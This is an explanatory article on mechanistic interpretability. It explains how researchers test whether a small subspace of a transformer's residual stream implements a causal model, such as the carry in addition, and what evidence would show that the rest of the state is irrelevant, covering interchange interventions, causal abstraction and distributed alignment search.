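# Small causal models inside the residual stream: how they are separated from the rest, and what would show the rest is irrelevant

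## The residual stream, causal models and interventions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Between input and prediction it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and no engineer decides what those numbers stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from these numbers what procedure the network follows. Researchers often report that a few directions in one of the vectors hold the variables of a simple procedure, such as the carry in an addition, and that the rest of the vector doesn't matter for the task. If that is right, we can replace thousands of numbers with two or three variables and still predict what the network will do on that task.

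### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe both in the same way. The component reads the running vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back through another linear map. Since components only ever add, the vector after any number of layers is a plain sum:

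$$h = \text{embedding} + \text{the outputs of all earlier components}$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer and position, on one input, is a *state*. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the state into a score for every possible next token. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, so a state contains a lot that no later layer needs.

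Elhage and colleagues put the residual stream at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 4,096. A carry is only one bit, but the same vector has to serve every task the model can do. Many neurons also share these dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A single attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention component) typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to different subspaces. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that some layers in two language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces, which later layers read.

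There is no reason to expect a variable such as the carry to sit in a single coordinate of the residual stream. Every component reads from and writes to the stream through linear maps, so one can rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation inside each map, and get a network with the same outputs but different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained model of 200 million parameters, after a small change to its normalisation step, and its prediction error barely changed. In practice, the axes of trained models are still a little special. They found that in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models trained with a random rotation built in performed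 just as well, so the special axes look like a by-product of training.

A variable may therefore lie along any direction, or across a few of them, and projecting the state $h$ onto the subspace they span picks out the component along those directions. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, then $UU^\top h$ is the component of the state inside their subspace (*the part*), and $h - UU^\top h$ is everything else (*the remainder*). For example, with the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the state (5, 0) splits into a part (1.8, 2.4) and a remainder (3.2, −2.4).

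Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, measure from the average state $\mu$ instead of from zero:

$$h \mapsto \mu + UU^\top (h - \mu)$$

This intervention keeps the variation inside the subspace and fixes the rest of the activation at its average. Replacing $UU^\top$ with $I - UU^\top$ instead fixes the component inside the subspace at its average and keeps the variation outside it.

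### A causal model of addition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. School addition of two-digit numbers fits in four lines:

- ones sum = the two ones digits added together
- tens sum = the two tens digits added together
- carry = 1 if the ones sum exceeds 9, otherwise 0
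- output = 10 × (tens sum + carry) + the last digit of the ones sum

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 27 + 64 as an example. The ones sum is 11, the tens sum is 8, the carry is 1 and the output is 91. Setting the carry to 0 by hand is an *intervention*, which overrides one mechanism with a constant and leaves the others running. The ones sum is still 11, so the last digit is still 1, but nothing is carried into the tens digit, so the output is 81.

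Changing the carry is meant to produce a wrong sum, because right answers alone can't distinguish the carry algorithm from other correct methods. A lookup table of every pair of two-digit numbers also gives 91, but it has no carry to change. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about networks. The weights and activations already give a complete causal account of a network, but one that nobody can follow, and simple algorithms for a task are easy to invent. The hard part is showing that a given algorithm describes what happens inside the network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, proposes the carry algorithm as a hypothesis about a model's internal computation, which could be false even if the model adds perfectly.

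### Interventions on the network

An intervention on a network stops the computation at some layer and position, changes the state, and lets the remaining layers run. Nobody knows in advance which numbers represent "carry = 0", so the usual method is to copy them from another run where the carry is 0. This is an *interchange intervention*. The *base* input is the one being run, and the *source* input supplies the copied value.

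Take "The sum of 27 and 64 is" as the base and "The sum of 18 and 11 is" as the source. In the source the ones digits add up to 9, so there is no carry. An experimenter who suspects that the directions in $U$ hold the carry runs the source and records its state $h_s$ at the chosen layer, on the last token. The base run up to the same place gives $h_b$. The experimenter then builds a mixed state, with the part from the source and the remainder from the base, and lets the base run continue from it:

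$$h' = h_b + UU^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

The same swap in the causal model gives 81, so an answer of 81 from the network supports the hypothesis. If the network still answers 91, the swap changed nothing that the answer depends on. An answer of 29 would mean that the swapped directions transferred the whole source answer, not just its carry. One pair is weak evidence, so researchers test many pairs and report the share on which the network and the causal model agree.

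If $U$ covers every dimension, the formula copies the whole state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment like this on a small Qwen model that was weighing several candidate answers in writing. The experimenters replaced the state from just before the model mentioned one candidate with the state from just before it mentioned another. The model then named the second candidate with probability 0.70 and the first with probability 0.28. The effect is large, but because the whole state was swapped, it can only show which layer and position matter, not which directions. The paper does not claim to have isolated a variable.

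The choice of directions can decide the result, as a toy network in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, makes clear. The network computes "A and B" from two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden values:

$$h_1 = 0.94A - 0.34B, \qquad h_2 = 0.34A + 0.94B$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. One hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds A. If the base input has A false and B true, and the source input has both true, then copying A from the source should change the answer to "true". Copying $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis fails. But the hidden values are just the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives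 a total of 1.88, which changes the answer to "true". The two tests use the same network and differ only in the axes the experimenter chose. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation instead of guessing it.

For real addition, the results vary with the model. In small transformers trained on arithmetic, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that an interchange that toggles only the deciding carry flips only the answer digit that depends on it. In Llama-3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry. Their swaps appeared to work on pairs where the carry and the answer's tens digit always changed together, but the effect disappeared with randomly chosen source inputs. They concluded that the swapped directions probably held the tens digit.

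### Reading a variable is not the same as using it

Looking for a carry with a *linear probe* takes less work. We run the model on many additions, save the states, label each with its true carry, and fit a weighted sum of the coordinates to predict the label. If the probe does well on additions not used to fit it, the states contain the carry in a form that a linear map can extract.

Information stays in the residual stream whether or not any later layer reads it, and a probe with thousands of coordinates will use any direction that correlates with the label. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* calls decodability "a property of a reader". *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing, a method from 2021, with making this distinction explicit. Amnesic probing removes the information a probe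 relies on and then checks the model's behaviour. It showed that how well a probe reads something need not match how much the task depends on it.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read arithmetic carries from the states of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, with similar success across its layers. Dalton then tried to change the carry in 64 pairs of problems where flipping it should change only one digit of the answer. Swapping a trained set of directions produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of pairs in the final model and 1.6% in an earlier training checkpoint. Copying the full activations of eight tokens at one layer never produced it. These failures don't prove that the model ignores the carry, because Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place, or the model may store the carry in a non-linear form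 or spread it over many positions.

A variable can be easiest to read in one layer and have the most influence in another. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of research-planning conversations and tested where it represents its partner's expertise on a four-level scale. A probe did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. The study then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their states at a chosen layer. This moved a readout at the last layer by 1% of the full difference when done at layer 8, and by 86% when done at layer 36. By layer 40, the probe could barely read the partner's expertise. The intervention at layer 8 may have had little effect because later attention layers copy the information again from earlier tokens, which the experiment did not change.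 The study covers one model and 28 synthetic conversations, so the exact layers may not carry over.

Removing a readable direction is a stronger test of whether a model uses it than probing is, but it can still miss some uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting the directions they found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. However, interventions on the inputs to attention showed that the same directions help compute where attention goes, so the model probably does use them.

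### Two claims

The finding described at the start combines two claims. The first is that *the part implements the causal model*, meaning that copying the part from a source run changes the network's answer just as copying the matching variable changes the causal model's answer. The second is that *the remainder is irrelevant to the behaviour*, meaning that the answer stays the same when the part is held fixed and the remainder is given values from other inputs.

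Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, because the interchange intervention above leaves the remainder at its base value in every trial, so the remainder can still affect the output as it normally does. In the addition example, the network needs a tens sum of 8 and a last digit of 1 to answer 81. If the part holds only the carry, both have to reach the output some other way, most likely through the remainder. The second claim is plausible only for a part that holds everything the output depends on.

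Even then, the remainder might contain a spare copy of a variable. In the small arithmetic models, the carry reaches the answer by redundant routes, and no single component is necessary. Researchers can also steer a network through directions it doesn't rely on. Sutter and colleagues found two directions in Llama-3.1 8B that let them control the carry, but deleting both lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

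Kean and Boix-Adsera tested both the subspace and the remainder on a task where the model judges whether a short logical argument is valid. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, they found a two-dimensional subspace that was enough by itself. When they froze the other 4,094 dimensions at their average, the model judged arguments about as well as before. When they froze the two dimensions and kept the rest, it fell to roughly chance. Neither result guarantees the other. If the remainder had contained a spare copy of the information, for example, the first result would have been the same, but freezing the two dimensions would have done little damage. Neither experiment set a variable to a chosen value, so the results don't show which causal model, if any, the two dimensions implement. The remainder was irrelevant only to judging arguments. With it frozen, the model did much worse at multiplication, factual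 questions and working-memory tasks.

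## What it means for part of a vector to implement a causal model

To test either claim, we need to know which interventions on the network match which interventions on the causal model, and which results have to agree. Geiger and colleagues define this exactly. They rewrite the network's state in new coordinates, assign some of these coordinates to variables of the causal model, and require that setting the assigned coordinates has the same results as setting the variables. The definition constrains the assigned coordinates much more than the others, so a network can meet it without the other coordinates being irrelevant.

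### From coordinates to variables

The rewriting step is a *bijective translation*. It applies a function that we can undo exactly, the *alignment map* $\phi$, to the network's values. If $F$ is the rule by which the network computes those values, the rule in the new coordinates is

$$F^* = \phi \circ F \circ \phi^{-1}$$

The translated version converts the vector back to its original form, computes as before, and converts the result again. The conversion loses no information, so both versions describe the same network. Undoing the 20-degree rotation in the toy network was such a translation. In practice $\phi$ is usually a rotation. Its form must be limited in some way, because an unrestricted $\phi$ can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

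An experimenter sets one of the new coordinates by computing $\phi(h)$, overwriting that coordinate and applying $\phi^{-1}$. This may change thousands of the original numbers, but it acts like setting a single variable. For Geiger and colleagues, that means setting two different variables gives the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice leaves only the second value. Adding a fixed vector to the state doesn't meet the second condition, because adding it twice doubles the change.

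The second step is an *alignment*, which sorts the network's variables (here, the new coordinates) into non-overlapping cells. Each variable of the causal model gets one non-empty cell. Another cell, $\Pi_\bot$, contains any remaining coordinates, which Geiger and colleagues call "forgotten", and may be empty. At a given layer and position, the part is the set of coordinates assigned to causal variables, and the remainder is the set of coordinates in $\Pi_\bot$.

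Each assigned cell also needs a map from its coordinates to values of its variable, for example from (0.9, 2.1) to "carry = 1". To build this map, we run both the network and the causal model on each input and pair the numbers in the cell with the variable's value. If two inputs produce the same numbers in the cell but different values of the variable, no consistent map exists and the alignment fails. The map is undefined for numbers that no input produces.

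The last step defines *constructive abstraction*. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the causal model. Write $L_i$ for the network under an intervention $i$, and $\omega(i)$ for the matching intervention on the causal model. $\text{Solve}$ gives the values that all the variables take, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the causal model's. Then $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers,

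$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In the earlier example of 27 + 64 with the carry copied from 18 + 11, we can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the causal model. Both routes must give 81 and agree on every other variable, so the cell for the tens sum must still contain 8.

Researchers usually check less than this. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, requires only that the outputs agree for every pair of source and base inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, requires agreement only on a chosen dataset of input pairs. The exact definition is also all-or-nothing, while the share of swaps that agree can vary.

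The full condition is demanding even for the part alone, because two settings of a cell that map to the same value of the variable must have the same effects, as far as the causal model can express them. Beckers and Halpern (2018), who introduced constructive abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against merging three variables into their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

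### What the definition requires of the remainder

The matching $\omega$ covers only interventions that set whole assigned cells, and Geiger and colleagues explicitly exclude $\Pi_\bot$, the cell of forgotten variables. The definition therefore places no condition on what happens when a forgotten variable is set. During the interventions that $\omega$ covers, the forgotten variables are still computed by their own rules and can affect the output.

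One of their examples shows how large that effect can be. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with three hidden values:

$$y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

The output is half the sum of the three hidden values. For inputs 7 and 3, the hidden values are 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues then put $y_3$ in $\Pi_\bot$, which leaves a causal model without $y_3$. The output of this model is half of $y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2$, so it depends directly on the inputs. This is a valid constructive abstraction, since setting $y_1$ or $y_2$ has the same result in both models. But $y_3$ still affects the output of the original model. If we replace its value with 3, its value from a run on 2 and 1, the output drops from 7 to 3.5.

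In another example, $\Pi_\bot$ contains an entire hidden layer. A network with hand-set weights takes four shapes as input and checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. Each of the first two results is assigned four neurons in the first hidden layer. The second hidden layer is assigned to no variable, yet the answer can reach the output only through it. The network and the causal model agree on every input and every swap of the assigned neurons' values, but overwriting the second layer can force either answer.

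The definition limits the remainder indirectly, because an intervention on the part must give the same answer as the matching intervention on the causal model, whatever remainder the base input supplies. This amounts to a test of the remainder when the whole computation passes through one vector and the causal model's answer depends only on variables held in the part. Testing every pair of inputs then combines each value of the part with the remainder from every base input. If the answer always follows the part, no swap of the remainder among those inputs can change it. This argument fails for the carry, because the answer also depends on the tens sum and the last digit. It is also weaker for transformers, where a swap at one position leaves all the other positions at their base values.

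Beckers and Halpern's original definition is much stricter about leftover variables. They interpret an intervention on the detailed model by asking which states of the simple model remain possible after it. Fixing only leftover variables rules out none of those states, so it counts as no intervention on the simple model. Their *strong abstraction* covers every intervention that has an interpretation, and constructive abstraction is a special case of it, so in their version fixing a leftover variable must leave the simple model's variables unchanged. The network for the larger of two numbers fails this test because fixing $y_3$ changes its output.

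Beckers and Halpern illustrate the problem with a falling object. The detailed model has its mass, speed and height, and the simple model has only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because speed and height can still vary, so in the simple model this intervention counts as doing nothing. But doubling the mass at a given speed and height doubles both energies, so the simple model is not a strong abstraction. Their remedy is to allow only interventions that set all three quantities, which rules out intervening on mass alone. Excluding $\Pi_\bot$ is a similar restriction, applied to every forgotten variable at once.

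"Constructive abstraction" is used in two ways. It can mean that leftover variables have no effect, or only that nobody has assigned them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application of the theory to neural networks, followed Beckers and Halpern's version.

### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

A researcher who calls the remainder irrelevant could be making any of four claims:

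1. *It is unassigned.* Its coordinates lie in $\Pi_\bot$. The researcher decides this, so no experiment can refute it.
2. *It is swap-invariant.* With the part held fixed, giving the remainder its value from any other studied input leaves the output unchanged.
3. *It is inert.* With the part held fixed, no setting of the remainder changes the output, even a setting that no input produces.
4. *It is uninformative.* Nobody could use it to work out the value of the variable.

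Inertness implies swap-invariance but is a stronger condition. A single swap that changes the output shows that the remainder is neither inert nor swap-invariant. However many swaps leave the output unchanged, they can't prove that the remainder is inert, because an untried setting might still change the output. Kean and Boix-Adsera froze the remainder at its average, which tests only one setting, though on every input.

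Whether the remainder is informative is a separate question. It might contain a perfect copy of the carry that no later layer uses, and so be informative without affecting the output. It might also affect the output through something unrelated to the carry. In the bracket-matching transformers that Sharma and colleagues trained, removing a few random directions lowered accuracy substantially, but removing the same number of directions from which a probe could decode the distance between brackets had almost no effect.

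Claims 2 and 3 also depend on what counts as the output. The remainder may change the probability of the network's answer without ever changing which answer it gives.

### A state with two numbers

Suppose a state has only two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. The first is always 1 or −1. The network computes the score

$$s = a + 0.1b$$

and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. On the inputs we study, $b$ lies between −5 and 5 and is independent of $a$. The causal model has one variable, $A$, and answers "yes" when $A = 1$. We assign $a$ to $A$ and leave $b$ in $\Pi_\bot$.

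The score is between 0.5 and 1.5 when $a = 1$, and between −1.5 and −0.5 when $a = -1$. Swapping $a$ therefore always gives the answer that the causal model predicts, and swapping $b$ never changes the answer. But $b$ does affect the score, and setting it to 20 while $a = -1$ raises the score to 1, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

How much this matters depends on whether any input produces $b = 20$. If none does, the experiment has put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and we may learn little from it about normal behaviour. If some new input does produce it, the causal model gives the wrong answer on that input even without an intervention. So we can't assume that what is irrelevant on one set of inputs is also irrelevant on another.

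Swapping $b$ can change the score without changing the answer. Suppose the score is the log-odds of "yes", as in many classifiers. With $a = 1$, swapping $b$ from −5 to 5 raises the probability of "yes" from 62% to 82%. So $b$ is swap-invariant if a study counts only answers, but not if it measures probabilities.

In this set-up $b$ is uninformative about $a$, but that also depends on the inputs. If $b$ equaled $5a$ on every studied input, $a$ could be computed exactly from $b$. The network's rule would be the same, though, so swapping $b$ would still never change the answer.

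### The behavioural null-space

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a formal description of changes that don't affect behaviour. They begin with a single weight matrix $W$. Its null-space contains every vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, so adding $v$ to a state leaves the product unchanged. For a function $\psi$, such as everything the network computes from some layer onwards, and a set $X$ of states, they define the *behavioural null-space* as

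$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

Unlike the null-space of a matrix, the behavioural null-space depends on which states we consider. It can shrink as $X$ grows, because $v$ has to be harmless on each new state too.

We can work it out for the two-number example. Let $\psi$ be the answer and $X$ the states with $a = \pm 1$ and $b$ between −5 and 5. Adding $(p, q)$ to a state changes its score by $p + 0.1q$. Scores in $X$ come as close to zero as 0.5 but no closer, so

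$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{(p, q) : |p + 0.1q| < 0.5\}$$

This set is a band, not a subspace. It contains (0, 4) but not (0, 8), so doubling a harmless change can make it harmful. It also contains (0.4, 0), a change to the part alone. Grant and colleagues describe a similar case, in which behaviour depends only on the sign of the value in a subspace, so moving that value further from zero makes no difference.

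A swap from $b = -5$ to $b = 5$ never changes the answer, but it adds (0, 10), which lies outside the band. The null-space contains only changes that are harmless from every state in $X$, and adding 10 to $b = 5$ gives 15, which changes the answer when $a = -1$. Swap-invariance is therefore a weaker claim than that the differences between remainders lie in the null-space.

If we let $b$ take any value, the band shrinks to the line $p + 0.1q = 0$. We get the same line if we keep the original states but let $\psi$ be the score instead of the answer. The line runs along the direction (−0.1, 1), about 6 degrees from the $b$ axis. If we rotate the coordinates by that angle, the remainder lies on this line and has no effect on the score, but the part now holds $a + 0.1b$ instead of $a$. In this network, we can't have both a part that holds exactly our variable and a remainder that has no effect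 on the score. In a deeper network, every direction may affect the score, because the later layers aren't linear.

Grant and colleagues include a leftover subspace in their description of an alignment and equate it with the behavioural null-space. This claims far more than placing coordinates in $\Pi_\bot$ does. Distributed alignment search trains on swaps of the assigned coordinates, so a good result on those swaps doesn't show that the leftover subspace is behaviourally null.

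Grant and colleagues also warn that some changes are harmless in some contexts but not in others. In one toy network, an altered state produces class A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the alteration, no context value below 1 produces class C. An experimenter who tried only values below 0.75 would wrongly conclude that the alteration was harmless.

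It can also matter whether an experimenter swaps all of the remainder or only some of it. In another of their examples, the output depends on the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and $h_1$ equals $h_2$ on every natural input, so the two always cancel. Take the states (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1, −1). Copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the second state into the first leaves $y$ at 1. Copying only $h_2$ changes $y$ to −1 and flips the output. The pair is swap-invariant, but $h_2$ alone is not. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models.

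### How the remainder affects the part

In the examples so far, later steps simply add up the coordinates. Transformers have a further complication, because most of them rescale the state before each component reads it. The simplified transformer block in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, follows this design, known as pre-normalisation. A common version divides the state by its root-mean-square size:

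$$\text{norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{(h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2)/d}}$$

The denominator includes every coordinate, so changing the remainder changes the size of the part that later components receive. Suppose the part has length 1 and the remainder, at right angles to it, has length 3. Ignoring the constant $d$, we divide by $\sqrt{10}$, and the part shrinks to 0.32. If we replace the remainder with one of length 10, the part shrinks to 0.10. A neuron that fires when the part exceeds 0.2 would then stop firing, even though we changed only the remainder.

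Normalisation divides by a positive number, so it never changes the sign of a linear reading or which of several readings is largest. An answer that depends only on those stays the same, but thresholds and probabilities may be affected. Fixing the remainder at its average can make the part larger after normalisation, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the average remainder is usually shorter than a typical one.

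Features whose directions aren't at right angles cause a different problem. Suppose the network writes a value $x$ along (1, 0) and another value $y$ along (0.6, 0.8), and later reads $x$ with the weights (1, −0.75). Those weights cancel $y$, so the network reads $x$ exactly. Now suppose an experimenter finds the direction (1, 0) and swaps the component of the state along it. That component is $x + 0.6y$, so the swap also copies some of $y$.

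With $x = -1$ and $y = 1$, the base state is (−0.4, 0.8). With $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, the source state is (0.4, −0.8). The swap produces (0.4, 0.8), from which the network reads $x$ as −0.2 instead of 1. If the answer is the sign of $x$, the swap does not change it. The experimenter might conclude that the direction (1, 0) is unrelated to $x$, even though the network writes $x$ there.

Skewed coordinates can separate two directions that aren't at right angles. If the alignment map converts the state to $(x, y)$, its coordinates along those directions, the experimenter can swap $x$ alone. Grant and colleagues allow any invertible matrix as the alignment map, so their maps can use skewed coordinates. The linear maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* preserve right angles, so they can't separate the two directions.

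Skewed coordinates stop working when a network has more features than dimensions, which is called *superposition*. For example, three features can lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. Adding 1 along the first direction then lowers the reading along each of the other two by 0.5. A linear map can't give all three their own coordinates, because the plane has only two. If the part is one of these features, changing it also changes what later layers read for the other two, even if the experimenter counts those as remainder.

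In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) group coordinates into blocks and give each block one variable. They prove that any invertible change of coordinates within a block preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Moving coordinates to new positions does too, as long as we keep track of which block each one belongs to. They also prove that any other change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

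The paper's simplest example has two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The new coordinates are $y_1$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, and $y_2 = x_2$. No information is lost, but reading $x_1$ now takes both coordinates, and setting $x_1$ to 0 means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ rather than setting a coordinate to a fixed value. The theorem has no forgotten cell, so it doesn't apply directly to a remainder. Still, it suggests that the axes we choose inside the part matter little compared with the boundary between the part and everything else.

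### Three senses of "small"

A causal model can be small because it has few variables, occupies few dimensions, or accounts for little of the variation in the state, and a model that is small in one of these senses need not be small in the others.

The number of variables in a causal model is a poor measure of its simplicity unless we also limit the values each variable can take. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. They merge everything that happens at one position in the list into a single variable, whose value is an infinite sequence. The merged model has fewer variables but is hardly easier to understand.

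Most claims about the residual stream concern its dimensions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* looks for each variable in a low-dimensional subspace, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) copies a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the state. One variable may still need several dimensions. In the equality network, for example, each true-or-false variable takes up four neurons, and Zaghw and colleagues cite work on image models in which a visual concept typically spans two to four directions.

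Variance measures how much a coordinate changes from input to input. In the two-number example, suppose $a$ is 1 or −1 equally often and $b$ is spread evenly between −5 and 5. The variance of $a$ is 1 and that of $b$ is about 8.3, so $a$ accounts for only 11% of the variance in the state, and a search for the direction of greatest variance would find $b$. But $a$ accounts for 92% of the variance in the score and completely determines the answer.

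## How the relevant part is found

A space of 4,096 dimensions has too many directions to test them all. Researchers used to test hand-picked groups of neurons one after another, which is slow and misses variables that are not aligned with the coordinate axes. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until swapping the values along them between inputs has the effect that a causal model predicts.

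### Distributed alignment search step by step

To look for the carry in addition, for example, we would do the following:

1. Choose a causal model, one of its variables, and a site, meaning a layer and a token position. DAS can test a hypothesis but can't come up with one.
2. Build pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, use the causal model to work out the answer to the base input when the variable takes its value from the source. This is the *counterfactual label*. For 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, it is 81. If both inputs have the same carry, it is the base input's own answer.
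3. Freeze the network's weights, so that training can change only the directions.
4. Start with a random orthogonal matrix $R$, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The rotated coordinates of a state $h$ are $R^\top h$.
5. Run both inputs, overwrite the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, rotate back, and let the base run continue.
6. Adjust $R$ so that the network gives the counterfactual label a higher probability, and repeat with more pairs.
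7. Test the finished $R$ on pairs that played no part in training.

If $P$ contains the first $k$ columns of $R$, the swap produces the state

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

This is the same interchange intervention as before, except that training finds the directions and the experimenter no longer has to guess them. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p(y^*_{b,s} \mid b, h')$$

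where $y^*_{b,s}$ is the counterfactual label and $p$ is the probability that the network gives it when the base run continues from $h'$. This is the usual cross-entropy loss. The probability changes smoothly with the directions, so training can improve them long before any answer flips. The score in the last step is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network's answer matches the label.

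The toy network for "A and B" is small enough to check by hand. Its two hidden values are the coordinates of the vector (A, B) rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we are searching for A with $k = 1$ and have reached the direction at 45 degrees, so $P = (0.71, 0.71)$.

Suppose the base input has A false and B true, with state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input has both true, with state (0.60, 1.28). The source state minus the base state is (0.94, 0.34), and its component along $P$ is 0.91. Adding 0.91 times $P$ to the base state gives (0.30, 1.58). These coordinates sum to 1.88, so the answer changes to "true", as the causal model predicts.

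With the same source, the swap gives a wrong answer when the base input has A true and B false, with state (0.94, 0.34). A is true in both inputs, so the answer should stay "false". The source state minus the base state is (−0.34, 0.94), whose component along $P$ is 0.42, so the swap gives (1.24, 0.64). The total is again 1.88, and the answer changes to "true". The swap copies the source's whole answer instead of A because the 45-degree direction measures the sum of the two hidden values, and the output depends on that sum.

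At 20 degrees, $P = (0.94, 0.34)$. The first swap still gives 1.88. In the second, the difference has no component along $P$, so the answer stays "false". Pairs in which the variable doesn't change are therefore as important as pairs in which it does. Even testing all 16 possible pairs doesn't determine the direction exactly, because any angle from about 14 to 23 degrees gives an IIA of 100%.

A single search can be quite short. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains for only five passes through its data at each candidate layer and position. But studies often run many searches and report the best one, so the final score should come from pairs not used in the searches. Geiger and colleagues, however, report IIAs on the training pairs for their first experiment.

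In that experiment, small networks learned to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both equal or both unequal). DAS found parts of the network that corresponded to the two equality relations with an IIA of 100%, while the best groups of neurons tested reached 73%. A rival causal model, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, scored near the 50% expected by chance.

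Their second experiment shows that a part can score perfectly as a match for a variable without storing that variable directly. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a part that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second search inside this part split it almost perfectly into two smaller parts, one for each word. So the part stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same search found no such split in the equality networks, which suggests that they do store the relation.

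### Learning the size of the part

DAS needs the number of dimensions in the subspace, $k$, before it starts. Trying every size for a state with 4,096 dimensions would take 4,096 searches, so researchers try a few and may miss the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposed *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size together with the directions.

Boundless DAS gives each variable a block of neighbouring rotated coordinates. If the block runs from $c_1$ to $c_2$, coordinate $i$ gets a weight between 0 and 1:

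$$m_i = \sigma\left(\frac{i - c_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\left(\frac{c_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how blurred the edges of the block are. The swap then mixes the two states according to these weights, with $\circ$ standing for multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

$$R^\top h' = (1 - m) \circ R^\top h_b + m \circ R^\top h_s$$

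Suppose the block runs from 0 to 100. With $\beta = 10$, coordinate 80 takes 88% of its value from the source and coordinate 120 takes 12%. With $\beta = 1$, the figures are practically 100% and 0%. Gradient descent can't move a sharp boundary, so training starts with a large $\beta$, which blurs the edges, and gradually lowers it to sharpen them. For the final test, the experimenters round every weight to 0 or 1.

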